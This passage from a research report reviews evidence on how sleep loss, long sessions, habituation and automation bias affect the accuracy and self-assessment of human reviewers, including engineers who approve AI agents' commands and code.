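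This and the finding that sleep loss makes people more cautious can both be true. Suppose a rested reviewer gets 90% of her verdicts right and estimates that she gets 80% right. Without sleep, she gets 75% right and estimates 70%. Her estimate is more cautious, but it fell by only ten points while her accuracy fell by 15, so she has missed a third of her decline. She still underestimates her accuracy, by five points instead of ten, so she will reread more than she needs to.

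It is uncertain whether real reviewers are like her, because the pooled analysis left out every study in which sleep-deprived people overestimated themselves. Those studies did not report the figures the calculation needed. Including them would probably have moved the result further towards overestimation.

### Confidence in single answers

Some of the best evidence on confidence in single answers contradicts the common claim that people short of sleep don't know how impaired they are. In 1994 Baranski, Pigeau and Angus kept 16 men awake for 46 hours and had them add numbers and state their confidence after each answer. The men's calibration did not change, according to a review by Boardman and colleagues. Baranski later tested 64 people over 28 hours awake on mental addition, general knowledge and a perceptual comparison. Calibration again did not worsen. People were overconfident about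 general knowledge, but no more so without sleep than with it.

Mental addition may be unusually easy to monitor. Someone who loses track halfway through a sum tends to notice, so her confidence drops with her accuracy. A reviewer who reads past a security hole has no such warning, because the code looks fine to her. In a 1997 experiment with 41 people, Baranski and Pigeau found that even on the perceptual comparison, participants' estimates of their overall performance became too high after staying accurate for 54 hours.

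People short of sleep judge their own performance less accurately on tasks that depend on memory or on recognising what is in a picture. The review describes an experiment by Harrison and Horne in which people who had missed a night's sleep were more confident in their wrong answers about when they had seen something. Mathew and colleagues found the same in a visual memory task with 15 men who had slept five hours a night for five nights.

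In Lust's experiment, forty-two people did a weapons identification task and judged after each response whether it had been right. Those who had slept only four hours recognised their correct responses as well as the others did, but they were more likely to think a wrong response was right. Cleo made a similar mistake in the earlier example of 200 verdicts, when she marked too few of her wrong ones as unsure.

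Medical diagnosis is closer to a reviewer's work. Aidman, Jackson and Kleitman (2018), in *Effects of sleep deprivation on executive functioning, cognitive abilities, metacognitive confidence*, kept 13 male Australian Army volunteers awake for 40 hours. Each morning and night on two consecutive days, they took tests of attention, memory and reasoning, and a medical diagnosis test in which they gave a decision and their confidence in it. Immediately after the sleepless night, their self-monitoring and self-regulation had declined significantly more than their other abilities. Aidman and colleagues suggest that poor decisions after sleep loss might stem more from this failure of self-monitoring than from weaker reasoning.

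If they are right, a tired reviewer's judgement of her own verdicts would deteriorate before the verdicts did. But 13 people, all young men, are very few for such a conclusion. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy fell when they had not slept, but Boardman and colleagues point out that this happened only in some test sessions, with no apparent pattern. A change in how the soldiers used the rating scale could also have weakened the correlation. The study is worth repeating with more people and a measure such as meta-d'.

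### Noticing a mistake

About a tenth of a second after a person makes a wrong response, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative signal called the error-related negativity. It appears whether or not the person notices the mistake. A positive signal, the error positivity, follows 200 to 400 milliseconds after the response. It is larger when the person notices the mistake, or appears only then.

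Boardman and colleagues found that sleep loss reduced the earlier signal in six of ten studies and the later signal in five of nine. When they pooled seven studies, both signals were smaller after sleep loss (p < 0.0001 for the earlier signal and p < 0.001 for the later one). Results varied considerably between studies for the earlier signal (I² = 71%) and hardly at all for the later one (I² = 8%). Two of the seven studies had unusual designs, but without them the pooled effects were still 5.2 and 3.0 standard errors from zero. *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, another review of brain responses, also describes a weaker earlier signal and more variable results for the later one. In one study it covers, the later signal was larger in sleep-deprived people who performed poorly.

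The signal can shrink even if people notice as many mistakes as before. Researchers average it over many errors, so if a tired person notices some errors sooner and others later, the average flattens even though each response is as strong as before. They therefore also had to ask people to report their errors.

Boardman, Cross and colleagues (2024), in *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss*, were the first to combine people's reports of their own errors with brain recordings in people short of sleep. They ran two studies with the same task. In one, 27 people who slept too little for several nights noticed a smaller share of their errors and took longer to notice them, and a brain signal called the error positivity shrank. In the other, 14 people went without sleep entirely, and neither their awareness of errors nor their brain signals changed.

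If a week of short nights harms error awareness more than a night with no sleep, which would be odd, the reason may be that people who have been up all night feel so tired that they watch themselves closely, while people several days into short sleep no longer feel unusual. The sleepiness curve in the 2003 experiment is consistent with that explanation. Having to report errors might also strengthen the effect.

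Another possible explanation is that 14 people were too few to show a clear effect. Finding a clear effect in one group but not in a smaller one does not establish that the two kinds of sleep loss differ, which would take a direct comparison. The pooled brain recordings also count against a real difference, because all seven studies used total sleep deprivation, lasting 20 to 34 hours, and overall they found weaker signals. Several short nights probably reduce error awareness, but the effect of one sleepless night remains unsettled.

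The errors in these experiments were slips, such as participants pressing a key when they should not have, so the results provide little evidence about engineers who approve a command because they misunderstand what it does.

### Learning from feedback

Reviewers sometimes find out they were wrong when a command fails or a colleague objects. In *Feedback Blunting* (2015), 13 people stayed awake for 62 hours and 13 slept normally. Both groups had to learn from feedback which items called for a response. The experimenters then reversed the rule without warning. The sleep-deprived group had difficulty learning the first rule and adapted very poorly to the reversal.

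Their skin conductance also changed less in response to feedback, which suggests that good and bad outcomes had less emotional effect on them. Lapses of attention did not explain their difficulty with the reversal, and they did not do significantly worse on a separate working-memory test. The experimenters interpret these results to mean that a tired person may notice an error but not connect it properly with the choice that caused it, or not care enough to change course.

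This failure is different from being unaware of an error. Suppose the engineer has restarted three servers with the same command and it fails on the fourth. She might read the failure message, be able to say that the command did not work, and still try it again. Asking her to estimate her error rate would not reveal the problem. However, 62 hours without sleep is far more than an on-call night usually requires, and the experiment provides no evidence about milder sleep loss.

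Other people's opinions seem to have the opposite effect. *Sleep Deprivation Disrupts the Gatekeeping Role of Confidence in Belief Updating* describes two experiments, with 36 and 49 participants, in which people learned whether peers agreed with them. They changed their beliefs more often after 24 hours awake than when rested. People normally hold on to the beliefs they are most confident about, but without sleep they gave these up more easily too. In part of the second experiment, participants could revise their confidence but not their beliefs. Their confidence fell further without sleep, particularly where it had been high, and those whose confidence fell most changed their beliefs more often once they were allowed to.

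The participants changed their minds more often even after peers had agreed with them. This is hard to defend as prudence, though giving more weight to colleagues might be sensible for someone who suspects that her own judgement is poor. In review work, the same tendency would make a second opinion less independent than it looks. If a tired engineer withdraws a verdict at 4 a.m. after a rested colleague questions it, her change of mind is weak evidence that the verdict was wrong, even if she had been sure of it a minute before.

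### Which judgements fail

After one or two nights without sleep, people usually feel sleepy and often rate their performance lower, so the general claim that people short of sleep do not know they are impaired is false in these cases. Enough experiments have found this to make it fairly certain, although nobody has shown how much people notice their impairment and how much they simply expect it. Either would be enough for an engineer deciding at 4 a.m. whether to wake the next person on the list, provided it led her to wake them.

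How sleepy people feel is a poor gauge of their impairment after many short nights in a row. The 2003 experiment is good evidence for this because it assigned the amount of sleep at random and lasted two weeks. People's estimates of their own performance probably drift in the same way, but this has not been proven. The decision at greatest risk comes at 11:30 on a Thursday morning, when the engineer has had a week of five-hour nights and must judge whether a review that found no problems missed any. The studies by Lust, by Mathew, and by Boardman and colleagues in 2024 all suggest that too little sleep makes people more likely to accept their own errors as correct. Together they involved 84 people, including some well-rested controls, and none of the participants was reviewing anything like code.

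*Too tired to know?*, a grant description from RJ, the Swedish research foundation that supports Sundelin's work, proposes a larger experiment with 300 people that would measure confidence, accuracy and how people compensate. The conditions would include nights of four hours' sleep. Until such results exist, an organisation has more reason to distrust a reviewer's self-assessment after a week of short nights than after one night awake, even though the reviewer who stayed up all night will look and feel worse.

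## What long stretches of review do to accuracy and confidence

Even a well-rested reviewer can read less accurately at 11:30 than at 9:00. In 1943 Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory version of their work, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial and reported the rare occasions when it made a double jump. Detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Psychologists have since found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in hundreds of laboratory studies, sometimes within five minutes of the start. The pattern is a group average that individuals seldom follow closely.

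### Three explanations for missed faults

Psychologists disagree about why detection falls. Some hold that paying close attention uses up a limited mental resource that rest restores. They point out that the decline is larger when the task is harder, and that sleep loss seems to make it worse. If they are right, an engineer who reads dense code all morning gets worse at telling faulty code from sound code.

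Others think that monotony lets attention drift. The engineer could still spot the fault, but she misses it because she is thinking about dinner. People report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and they perform better when experimenters make the task more varied. In one version of this account, mental capacity stays constant, but people gradually lose control over where they direct it.

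A reviewer may also be as able to spot errors as ever but have come to expect none. After a hundred sound pull requests, she may want stronger evidence before she objects to one. In signal detection terms, she has moved her cut-off. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2024), in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, describe such shifts as common in vigilance experiments. Losses of sensitivity, the ability to tell flawed work from sound work, seem to occur mainly when items come quickly and each takes a lot of mental work.

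Suppose a fresh reviewer rejects 80% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones, and that late in the morning she rejects only 65% of the faulty ones. The explanations predict different patterns in the rest of her work:

| | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Extra faults she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 80% | 10% | – |
| Depleted resources | 65% | about 10% | Mostly subtle ones |
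| Drifting attention | 65% | about 8% | Blatant and subtle alike |
| Shifted cut-off | 65% | about 4% | Mostly subtle ones |

The row for drifting attention assumes that she approves 19 of every 100 outputs without really reading them. Her d', the measure of sensitivity, would then seem to fall from 2.12 to about 1.78, even though she judges the outputs she does read as well as before. A lower d' late in a session therefore doesn't prove depletion. It would be more informative to check whether she has started to miss blatant faults.

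To separate these possibilities, Gyles and colleagues asked 180 people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, participants saw four three-digit numbers and pressed a key if they judged that the numbers came from malicious activity, which averaged 510, rather than normal activity, which averaged 490. One set in five was malicious. Between the first four minutes and the last four, the estimated share of trials on which people had stopped paying attention and were guessing rose from 5% to 7%. Their guesses also became less likely to be "malicious". But on the trials they attended to, their cut-off for calling a set malicious did not change and their estimates became slightly more precise, which is the opposite of what depletion predicts. The changes partly cancelled out, and the share of malicious sets they caught fell by only about one percentage point,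 too little to distinguish from no change.

This suggests that attention does drift, but that the effect can be minor. But the result may depend on how often something was wrong. In another experiment that Gyles and colleagues cite, at most 2% of the items were targets, and detection fell by roughly 35 percentage points from one six-minute block to the next. Dangerous commands are probably even rarer than that for someone who approves an agent's commands.

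### Accuracy and confidence within a four-minute block

The vigilance decrement, the decline in accuracy over a long stretch of review, would do less damage if reviewers became less confident as their accuracy fell. If the same mental process produces both a verdict and the confidence in it, the reviewers who lose the most sensitivity (the ability to tell good outputs from bad) should also lose the most resolution (how well their confidence separates their correct verdicts from their wrong ones).

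Researchers tested this prediction in four experiments with students at Columbia University and Radboud University. The first used data that Maniscalco and Lau had collected for their 2012 paper on meta-d', a measure of how informative a person's confidence is. In each trial, two discs of visual noise flashed on a screen for 33 milliseconds, and one contained a faint striped pattern. The student chose the disc she thought had the pattern, then rated her confidence from 1 to 4. Each block of about 100 trials took roughly four minutes and was followed by a break of up to a minute. The researchers pooled the first halves of all the blocks and compared them with the second halves. They calculated how much each student's d' and meta-d' changed, then correlated the two changes across students.

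| Experiment | Students analysed | Design | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 1,000 trials, confidence rated on each | −0.18 |
| 2 | 41 | 510 trials over two days, plus brain scans | 0.07 |
| 3 | 20 | 1,000 trials; in every other block, no ratings for the first 50 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 27 | As in experiment 3, but students staked points on their answers and learned their scores after each block | −0.08 |

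The researchers simulated 2,000 experiments in which verdicts and confidence were based on exactly the same evidence, to find out what a single process would produce. The correlation averaged 0.41 and was negative in fewer than 1% of the simulations. All four real correlations were significantly lower than expected from the simulations, with p values from 0.001 to 0.026.

The researchers describe the result as a trade-off between accuracy and insight. That claim is slightly stronger than the numbers support, since they are all close to zero and fit two unrelated changes equally well. The simulated students also used their confidence ratings almost perfectly and never changed what they meant by a 3 or a 4. Real people are less consistent, which alone would weaken the correlation. Even so, a manager who notices that a reviewer's accuracy has slipped shouldn't assume that her confidence has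 become less informative by a similar amount, or that it is still as informative as it was. Within blocks, resolution declined in the first experiment, and accuracy declined in the third and fourth.

Experiments 3 and 4 also tested whether rating confidence itself worsens performance. Students' d' fell by an average of 0.20 from the first half to the second in blocks where they rated their confidence in every answer or staked points on it, but changed by an average of +0.04 in blocks where they did neither for the first 50 trials. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), and it appeared with both confidence ratings and staked points. Relative to their accuracy, students' confidence in the second half was no more or less informative than in the other blocks.

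The researchers suggest that judging the picture and judging oneself draw on a common resource, located partly in the front of the brain. In experiment 2, students with more grey matter in that region had more informative confidence early in a block and kept up their accuracy better later on, but this is only a correlation in 41 people. Skipping the ratings may instead have helped by giving students rest. Every trial lasted the same time, so students who did not have to rate their confidence had 50 brief pauses with nothing to do.

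Either way, asking reviewers for their confidence on every item may make them miss more. If the engineer lost 0.20 of d' and still rejected 10% of sound outputs, she would miss about 26 of every 100 faults instead of 20. An organisation might accept the six extra misses if the ratings helped a colleague find more than six of the 26 missed faults. It could also ask for ratings on only some of the items, though none of these experiments tested a scattered sample. The loss built up over four minutes and the students then had a break, so it is uncertain whether it would keep growing or level off in an hour of uninterrupted review. The loss may also be different in code review, because a reviewer can look at a line for longer than 33 milliseconds.

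*Resilience of perceptual metacognition in a dual-task paradigm* describes four experiments, with 87 participants in total, in which people judged both the colour and the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence in each answer. Doing both tasks at once clearly made their answers worse but did not impair their ability to judge those answers. If self-assessment shares a resource with the main task, one might expect it to suffer too when people have more to do.

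This is consistent with the Columbia result. In both cases, the extra load made people less accurate but no worse at judging their own accuracy, as we would expect if they prioritized self-assessment over the task. But doing two tasks at once is different from doing one task for a long time.

### Two hours of mammograms

Vigilance experiments use students, flashing shapes and targets that don't matter. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that these conditions largely cause the vigilance decrement. Field evidence is scarce because studying rare targets requires enormous samples. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found 608 studies of the decrement in one medical database but only four that had examined it in real work.

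Breast screening is a good place to look for declining vigilance. In England, two trained readers examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Fewer than one woman in a hundred turns out to have cancer. The readers work through batches of about 35 women, usually in the same order, so if vigilance declines during a batch, both readers will be least alert when they examine the same women's X-rays.

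*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial covering 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres. In half the batches, the two readers worked in opposite orders, so women near the end of one reader's batch were near the start of the other's. If vigilance fell during a batch, the reversed order should have led to more disagreements between readers and more cancers found.

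Results were nearly the same whether readers worked in opposite orders or the same order. They found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, recalled 4.14% and 4.17%, and disagreed about 3.43% and 3.48%. Before the trial, older records had led the researchers to hope for one extra cancer detected per 2,000 women. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the difference is one per 2,500, so the benefit they had hoped for is unlikely.

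The null result doesn't by itself rule out a real decline, because reversing the order could have been a poor remedy for one. The trial software had also recorded each woman's place in the batch, so the researchers could look for a decline directly. The odds that a reader would detect a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman as for the first (odds ratio 0.99, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.05), but the recall rate fell from 6.4% for the first woman to 4.6% for the 40th. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) had seen a hint of this at a single centre, where seven readers recalled more women among the first ten after a break than among the next ten.

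Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes. For the 2024 analysis, the researchers therefore combined batches that a reader had examined without a 20-minute break between them, and followed sessions up to the 200th woman, which took most readers more than two hours. To count misses, they also included cancers found within three years of screening. Over 200 women, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per woman from 74 seconds to 55. The share of cancers that readers detected did not change significantly. The pattern was the same whichever end of the batch readers had started from, so difficult cases coming first did not cause it.

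This looks like a stricter cut-off for recall. Readers became less willing to recall anyone and stopped searching sooner, with no corresponding loss of d', the measure of how well they tell cancer from its absence. At the start of a session they recall even women with only the faintest signs of cancer, nearly all of whom are healthy, so a stricter cut-off spares many healthy women a recall and misses few additional cancers.

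A small loss of detection in long sessions is still more likely than "no significant vigilance decrement" suggests. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five additional women, a change that was not statistically significant. Over 200 women, that makes the odds about 8% lower, with a plausible range from about 20% lower to 3% higher. Over 100 women, the odds are 3 to 5% lower. The 2024 paper contrasts its result with a study of 610,104 women in Norway, where cancers detected fell by 5% over the first 100 cases and false alarms by 19%. The two countries' detection estimates are very similar, though only the Norwegian one was statistically significant.

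If the 8% is real, then by the end of a 200-case session a reader recalls about 140 fewer women per 10,000 and detects roughly six fewer cancers than at the start. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. False alarms in breast screening cause anxiety and use up clinic time. For an engineer who approves an agent's commands, a false alarm may waste a minute and a missed deletion a week, so the same shift would do more harm than good.

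Mammogram readers might hold up better than Mackworth's volunteers because an X-ray stays on the screen until the reader has decided, whereas a radar blip disappears. The readers also set their own pace and take breaks when they like. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners in which performance declined over time only when the workload was high. Code reviewers are in a similar position to the mammogram readers, since a pull request doesn't disappear if they look away. A chatbot rater with a 15-minute timer has less control over her pace, so the mammogram results are a weaker guide to her work.

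### A working day on the telephone

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions wears people out and makes later decisions worse. In the best-known study, judges granted parole much more often in the morning and after a food break. Critics have argued that the study probably overestimated the effect.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more strictly in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before receiving the data, which covered 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses at a Swedish medical advice line. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone, from 0 (wait) to 4 (immediately). When the morning and afternoon shifts overlap in the early afternoon, calls from the same queue go roughly at random to nurses who have worked for six and a half hours or for about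 35 minutes. The researchers expected tired nurses to fall back on their usual rating for that type of complaint, and to rate calls as more urgent out of caution. They also compared calls taken before and after breaks in busy periods.

They found neither effect. Nurses late in their shift were about as likely as fresh ones to give their usual rating (odds ratio 1.07, interval 0.94 to 1.20), and their urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher, with an interval that just included zero. Before breaks, both differences were slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more probable if fatigue had no effect than if it had one.

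The figure of 22 makes the result sound firmer than it is. It depends on the range of effects the researchers allowed for under the alternative hypothesis, which was extremely wide, with a standard deviation of ten points on a five-point scale. With a standard deviation of one point, the same urgency estimate from the overlapping shifts would favour no effect by only about 2.4 to one. The intervals are better evidence, and they make it unlikely that a morning's work raised the average rating by more than about 0.15 points. They also rule out an effect as large as one that some of the same researchers had found at an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over half a day.

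Nobody checked whether the nurses' ratings were right. A tired nurse who overrated some callers and underrated others would have left the average unchanged, and might not have fallen back on her usual ratings either. The study is good evidence against a shift in nurses' decisions over a normal working day, but weak evidence about the accuracy of those decisions.

It also shows why a log of approvals can be hard to use as evidence of fatigue. The share of calls that nurses rated most urgent rose from 14.8% around eight in the morning to 21.1% around midnight. Different people call at midnight, which could explain the rise without decision fatigue. Engineers, too, may run different commands at four in the morning than at two in the afternoon, so a change in their refusals over the day could reflect the commands alone.

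Some field data do point to fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, which covers 23 articles, includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. The analysts became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb on days when they issued many forecasts. Unlike the nurses' ratings, these forecasts can be checked against actual earnings. But an analyst who issues many forecasts in a day also has less time for each, so hurry could explain the result without fatigue.

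### Long shifts and nights

The largest study of errors over whole shifts, *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna et al., 2018), analysed 2,922,377 examinations that radiologists had read remotely. Later checks had found 4,294 major errors (0.15%). These errors came nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. Shifts with a major error contained 119 examinations on average, compared with 68 for all shifts. Radiologists also made somewhat more errors after more consecutive days of work, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

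The difference in volume is weaker evidence of fatigue than it appears. If radiologists never tired and every examination carried the same 0.15% risk of error, a shift of 200 examinations would still be about twice as likely to contain an error as a shift of 100, because it offers more chances. Shift sizes varied so much (the standard deviation was 60 examinations) that even without fatigue, shifts with an error would average about 121 examinations, close to the actual average of 119.

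The timing of the errors is harder to explain without fatigue. If radiologists read scans at a steady rate and their risk of error stayed constant, errors in a 12-hour shift would come six hours in on average, not nine. But they may have read more scans towards the end of their shifts, and Hanna and colleagues counted errors at each hour rather than errors per scan.

Smaller studies avoid this problem by using error rates. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. They made major errors in 2% of their reports during the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. Patel and colleagues examined 10,090 body scans that 32 radiology fellows had read outside normal hours. According to AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, the fellows made clinically important errors in 2% of the scans they read by day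 and 3% of those they read at night, and 69% of them did worse at night. Radiology Business's *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift* reports that the error rate rose from about 2.5% in the first half of the night shift to 3.7% in the second, even though the fellows had less work at night than by day.

The lighter workload makes it unlikely that hurry caused the night-time errors. But by the second half of the night, the fellows had been on shift longer, had probably been awake longer and were near the low point of the body clock, and the comparison can't separate these causes. An employer choosing between a 20-minute break and an earlier finish needs to separate them, though one deciding only whether to trust verdicts at the end of a night shift may not.

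Workload may matter as well. AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* describes a study of 564 patients' brain and spine scans. Ivanovic and colleagues compared examinations with and without an error, which avoids the counting problem in the larger study. Errors were somewhat more likely on busier shifts, and the odds of an error were about 1.7 times as high at weekends. Errors were also more likely when the radiologist had taken longer over the scan, presumably because difficult scans take longer, so slow reading doesn't guarantee careful reading.

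Few of these studies recorded what the radiologists thought of their own work. Hanna and colleagues did, in an experiment where radiologists looked for fractures when rested and again after an overnight shift. AuntMinnie's *Night shifts take a toll on radiologist performance* reports that they were less accurate and less confident after the night shift. They spent 45% longer on each case, 36 seconds instead of 25, and took a third longer to first look at the fracture.

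When the reviewers were tired, their confidence fell along with their accuracy, as it usually does in people who have missed a night's sleep. They may have slowed down to compensate, but they still missed more than when they were rested. The drop in average confidence doesn't show that they were unsure about the cases they got wrong.

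## Telling fatigue from habituation and over-trust

Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and tiredness is only one possible reason. An employer who mistakes another cause for tiredness may pay for the wrong remedy, such as shorter shifts for reviewers who would be just as lax when rested.

Habituation, the decline in scrutiny that comes from repeated exposure, takes time to develop and can affect an engineer even when she is well rested. Automation bias, or following a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can occur with the first recommendation she sees. She may not look at the evidence, or may look at it but give it less weight than the recommendation.

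A reviewer may also check less because the AI has improved. Suppose 20 of every 100 pull requests from a coding agent used to contain a fault, and the reviewer caught 80% of them, so four faults got through. After an update, only five in 100 contain a fault. She now reads faster, catches 40% of them and lets three through. Her detection rate has halved, but slightly fewer faults reach the product and she spends much less time on review. Her trust is justified as long as she would go back to reading closely if the agent got worse.

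Each of these causes should respond differently to rest, repetition and a change in the machine:

| Why she checks less | After a good rest | After many reviews | When the machine starts making more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Her checking recovers | It declines during a long session and recovers by the next morning | She misses about the same share of errors, so more get through |
| Habituation | Her checking recovers little, if at all | It declines over weeks, even if she starts each day fresh | It stays weak until she notices some of the errors |
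| Automation bias | Little changes | It may be weak from the start, and weaker still if the machine is usually right | She accepts many of the new errors |
| Justified trust | Nothing changes | It declines as evidence of good work builds up, then levels off | It becomes stricter again |

These expectations describe pure cases, and a real reviewer may show a mixture. A two-week holiday doesn't isolate the effect of rest, because it is also a break from permission prompts, and people often start to notice something familiar again after a gap. It would be better to compare the engineer's first and last hours on the same day with her first hour the next morning. If she recovers every morning but her mornings get worse from month to month, she probably has both fatigue and habituation.

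### A night awake with an automated aid

In an experiment in Berlin, published in 2011, tired people relied less on an automated aid, even though relying on it more would have saved them effort. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that kept the oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide in a cabin within limits. When something broke, such as a valve, an alarm came on and the aid proposed a diagnosis. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs, each of which then stayed visible for ten seconds. For half of the students the aid only diagnosed faults, while for the rest it also carried out the repair once they confirmed it.

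Each student came twice, a week apart. One session ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half the students did the day session first. The aid was right every time until late in the second session, when it gave its first wrong diagnosis. Sixteen students therefore saw the error in the day session and 16 in the night session.

Seven of the 16 followed the wrong diagnosis by day, but only one did at night. A gap at least that large would arise about 4% of the time if the time of the session made no difference. When the aid was right, the students were also more careful at night. They checked 97% of the data they needed to verify its diagnoses, compared with 92% by day, and took 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6.

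The daytime mistakes seem to have come from checking too little. The seven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis opened, on average, 61.5% of the readings they needed to test it, while the nine who rejected it opened all of them. The seven had also checked less and less during the session, in which the aid had been right 18 times in a row. They were rested, so this looks more like habituation that led to automation bias than like fatigue.

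The psychologist G. R. J. Hockey's theory of compensatory control may explain the greater care at night. It holds that people who are tired or under stress put more effort into the goal they consider most important and let lesser goals slip. The Berlin students did report more effort at night. Their two side tasks were to click on an icon whenever it appeared and to record the carbon dioxide level every minute. They kept up the recording as well at night as by day, but they responded to the icon more slowly at night, and increasingly so as the night went on.

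For the last 40 minutes, the students had to work without the aid. Those whose aid had been carrying out the repairs took much longer to identify faults at night than by day, but those who had only received diagnoses did not. An engineer who lets an agent repair servers all night may check its commands carefully and still struggle if the agent stops at six in the morning and she has to take over.

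The experiment is good evidence that fatigue and over-trust can move in opposite directions, but the comparison depends on eight mistakes by 32 people. The researchers had also told the students that the aid was imperfect and that they should check its diagnoses. With about six faults in 40 minutes, they had plenty of time to do so. Checking may also have helped them stay awake, in which case they might have done less of it in a busier job. An engineer with five failing servers and a queue of commands has less time and may not have been warned.

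The students were not severely impaired either. Their average reaction time on the psychomotor vigilance task rose from 293 to 309 milliseconds. They had been awake all night and presumably knew this might impair them. The extra caution may be weaker after a week of short nights, when people's sleepiness ratings no longer rise as fast as their impairment.

A newer experiment with people trained for the job also found no increase in over-reliance. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 military personnel searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats during about 24 hours awake. Software circled possible targets, but it missed some and marked some harmless objects. Participants accepted 27% of the false cues they saw when rested, 21% in the session that began at 12:30 a.m. and 23% in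 the one that began at 7 a.m. They found about 79% of the targets throughout, and their stated trust in the software fell.

Participants' self-assessment was less stable. They rated their confidence in each reported object on a scale from 1 to 5. From these ratings, Smith and colleagues measured resolution as roughly the chance that a randomly chosen correct report has a higher rating than a randomly chosen false alarm. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Resolution fell from 0.75 when participants were rested to 0.70 the next morning, a loss of about a fifth of the margin over guessing. Participants' confidence in correct reports did not change, but their average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5.

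The participants became worse at recognising their own mistakes, though no more likely to accept the software's. A supervisor who looked only at how they used the software, or at how many targets they found, would have missed this. The statistical evidence for the decline is moderate, and an experiment of this size needs repeating.

It is also uncertain whether the software protected them from fatigue, because nobody searched without it when tired. The sessions without software all took place at 7 a.m. or 6 p.m. on the first day. The late sessions also came last for everyone, so practice may have hidden some of the effects of fatigue. Participants took 103 minutes to search with the software when rested and 73 minutes the next morning, whereas the Berlin students had slowed down to check more.

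### Seven months of AI-written code

Habituation is better studied through changes over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests that AI agents had submitted to public software projects on GitHub. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. They sorted the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and divided them into ten groups.

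Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Busy reviewers may be overrepresented in the later groups, so comparing each person's earlier reviews with their later ones is safer. By that comparison, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest did not change.

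There are two reasons to suspect habituation. First, the change developed over weeks and months, whereas tiredness from a long session would have passed by the next morning. Second, approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Tired reviewers would probably have approved more of their colleagues' code as well.

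Yu and colleagues did not measure fatigue. They had no data on sleep, working hours or breaks, and they did not compare the start of a session with its end. Fatigue may still have contributed. The typical time between submitting a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean that reviewers had longer queues, and people with long queues may hurry or work late. Since the records include the time of each review, researchers could test whether the same person approves more at the end of a long run of reviews than on the following morning.

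Better code could also explain part of the rise. The four main agents in the study all received updates in 2025, and nobody measured the quality of their output. Yu and colleagues still think habituation is more likely than justified trust, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that if reviewers had only come to trust the agents for good reason, they would have approved more but inspected the code as thoroughly as before.

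This argument is weaker than it looks, because comments do not measure how closely a reviewer reads the code. A reviewer usually comments on a line because she has found a problem or has a question, so if the code improved, she would approve more and comment less even if she still read every line. And if she had good evidence that an agent had improved, she could reasonably read its code less closely.

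The study includes some checks against this explanation. Approvals were more closely related to the number of agent pull requests a person had reviewed than to the calendar date, whereas the effect of updates to the agents should depend on the date. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and half of them had done 17 reviews or fewer, which is too few to separate the two effects reliably. Experience can also improve the code itself, because developers who work with agents learn which tasks to give them and how to describe those tasks.

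People who reviewed several agents became more lenient towards Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. Improvements in all three agents could explain that pattern, though an improvement in only one would not. The size of the pull requests hardly changed, but their difficulty could have, because a 50-line change may be simple or very hard to get right.

Habituation probably accounts for some of the increase, because people are unlikely to read their two-hundredth routine pull request as closely as their first. Measuring how much would require counting the faults in code that reviewers approved early on and in code they approved later. Without that count, a rising approval rate is a reason to check a reviewer's work, but it doesn't prove that the work has deteriorated.

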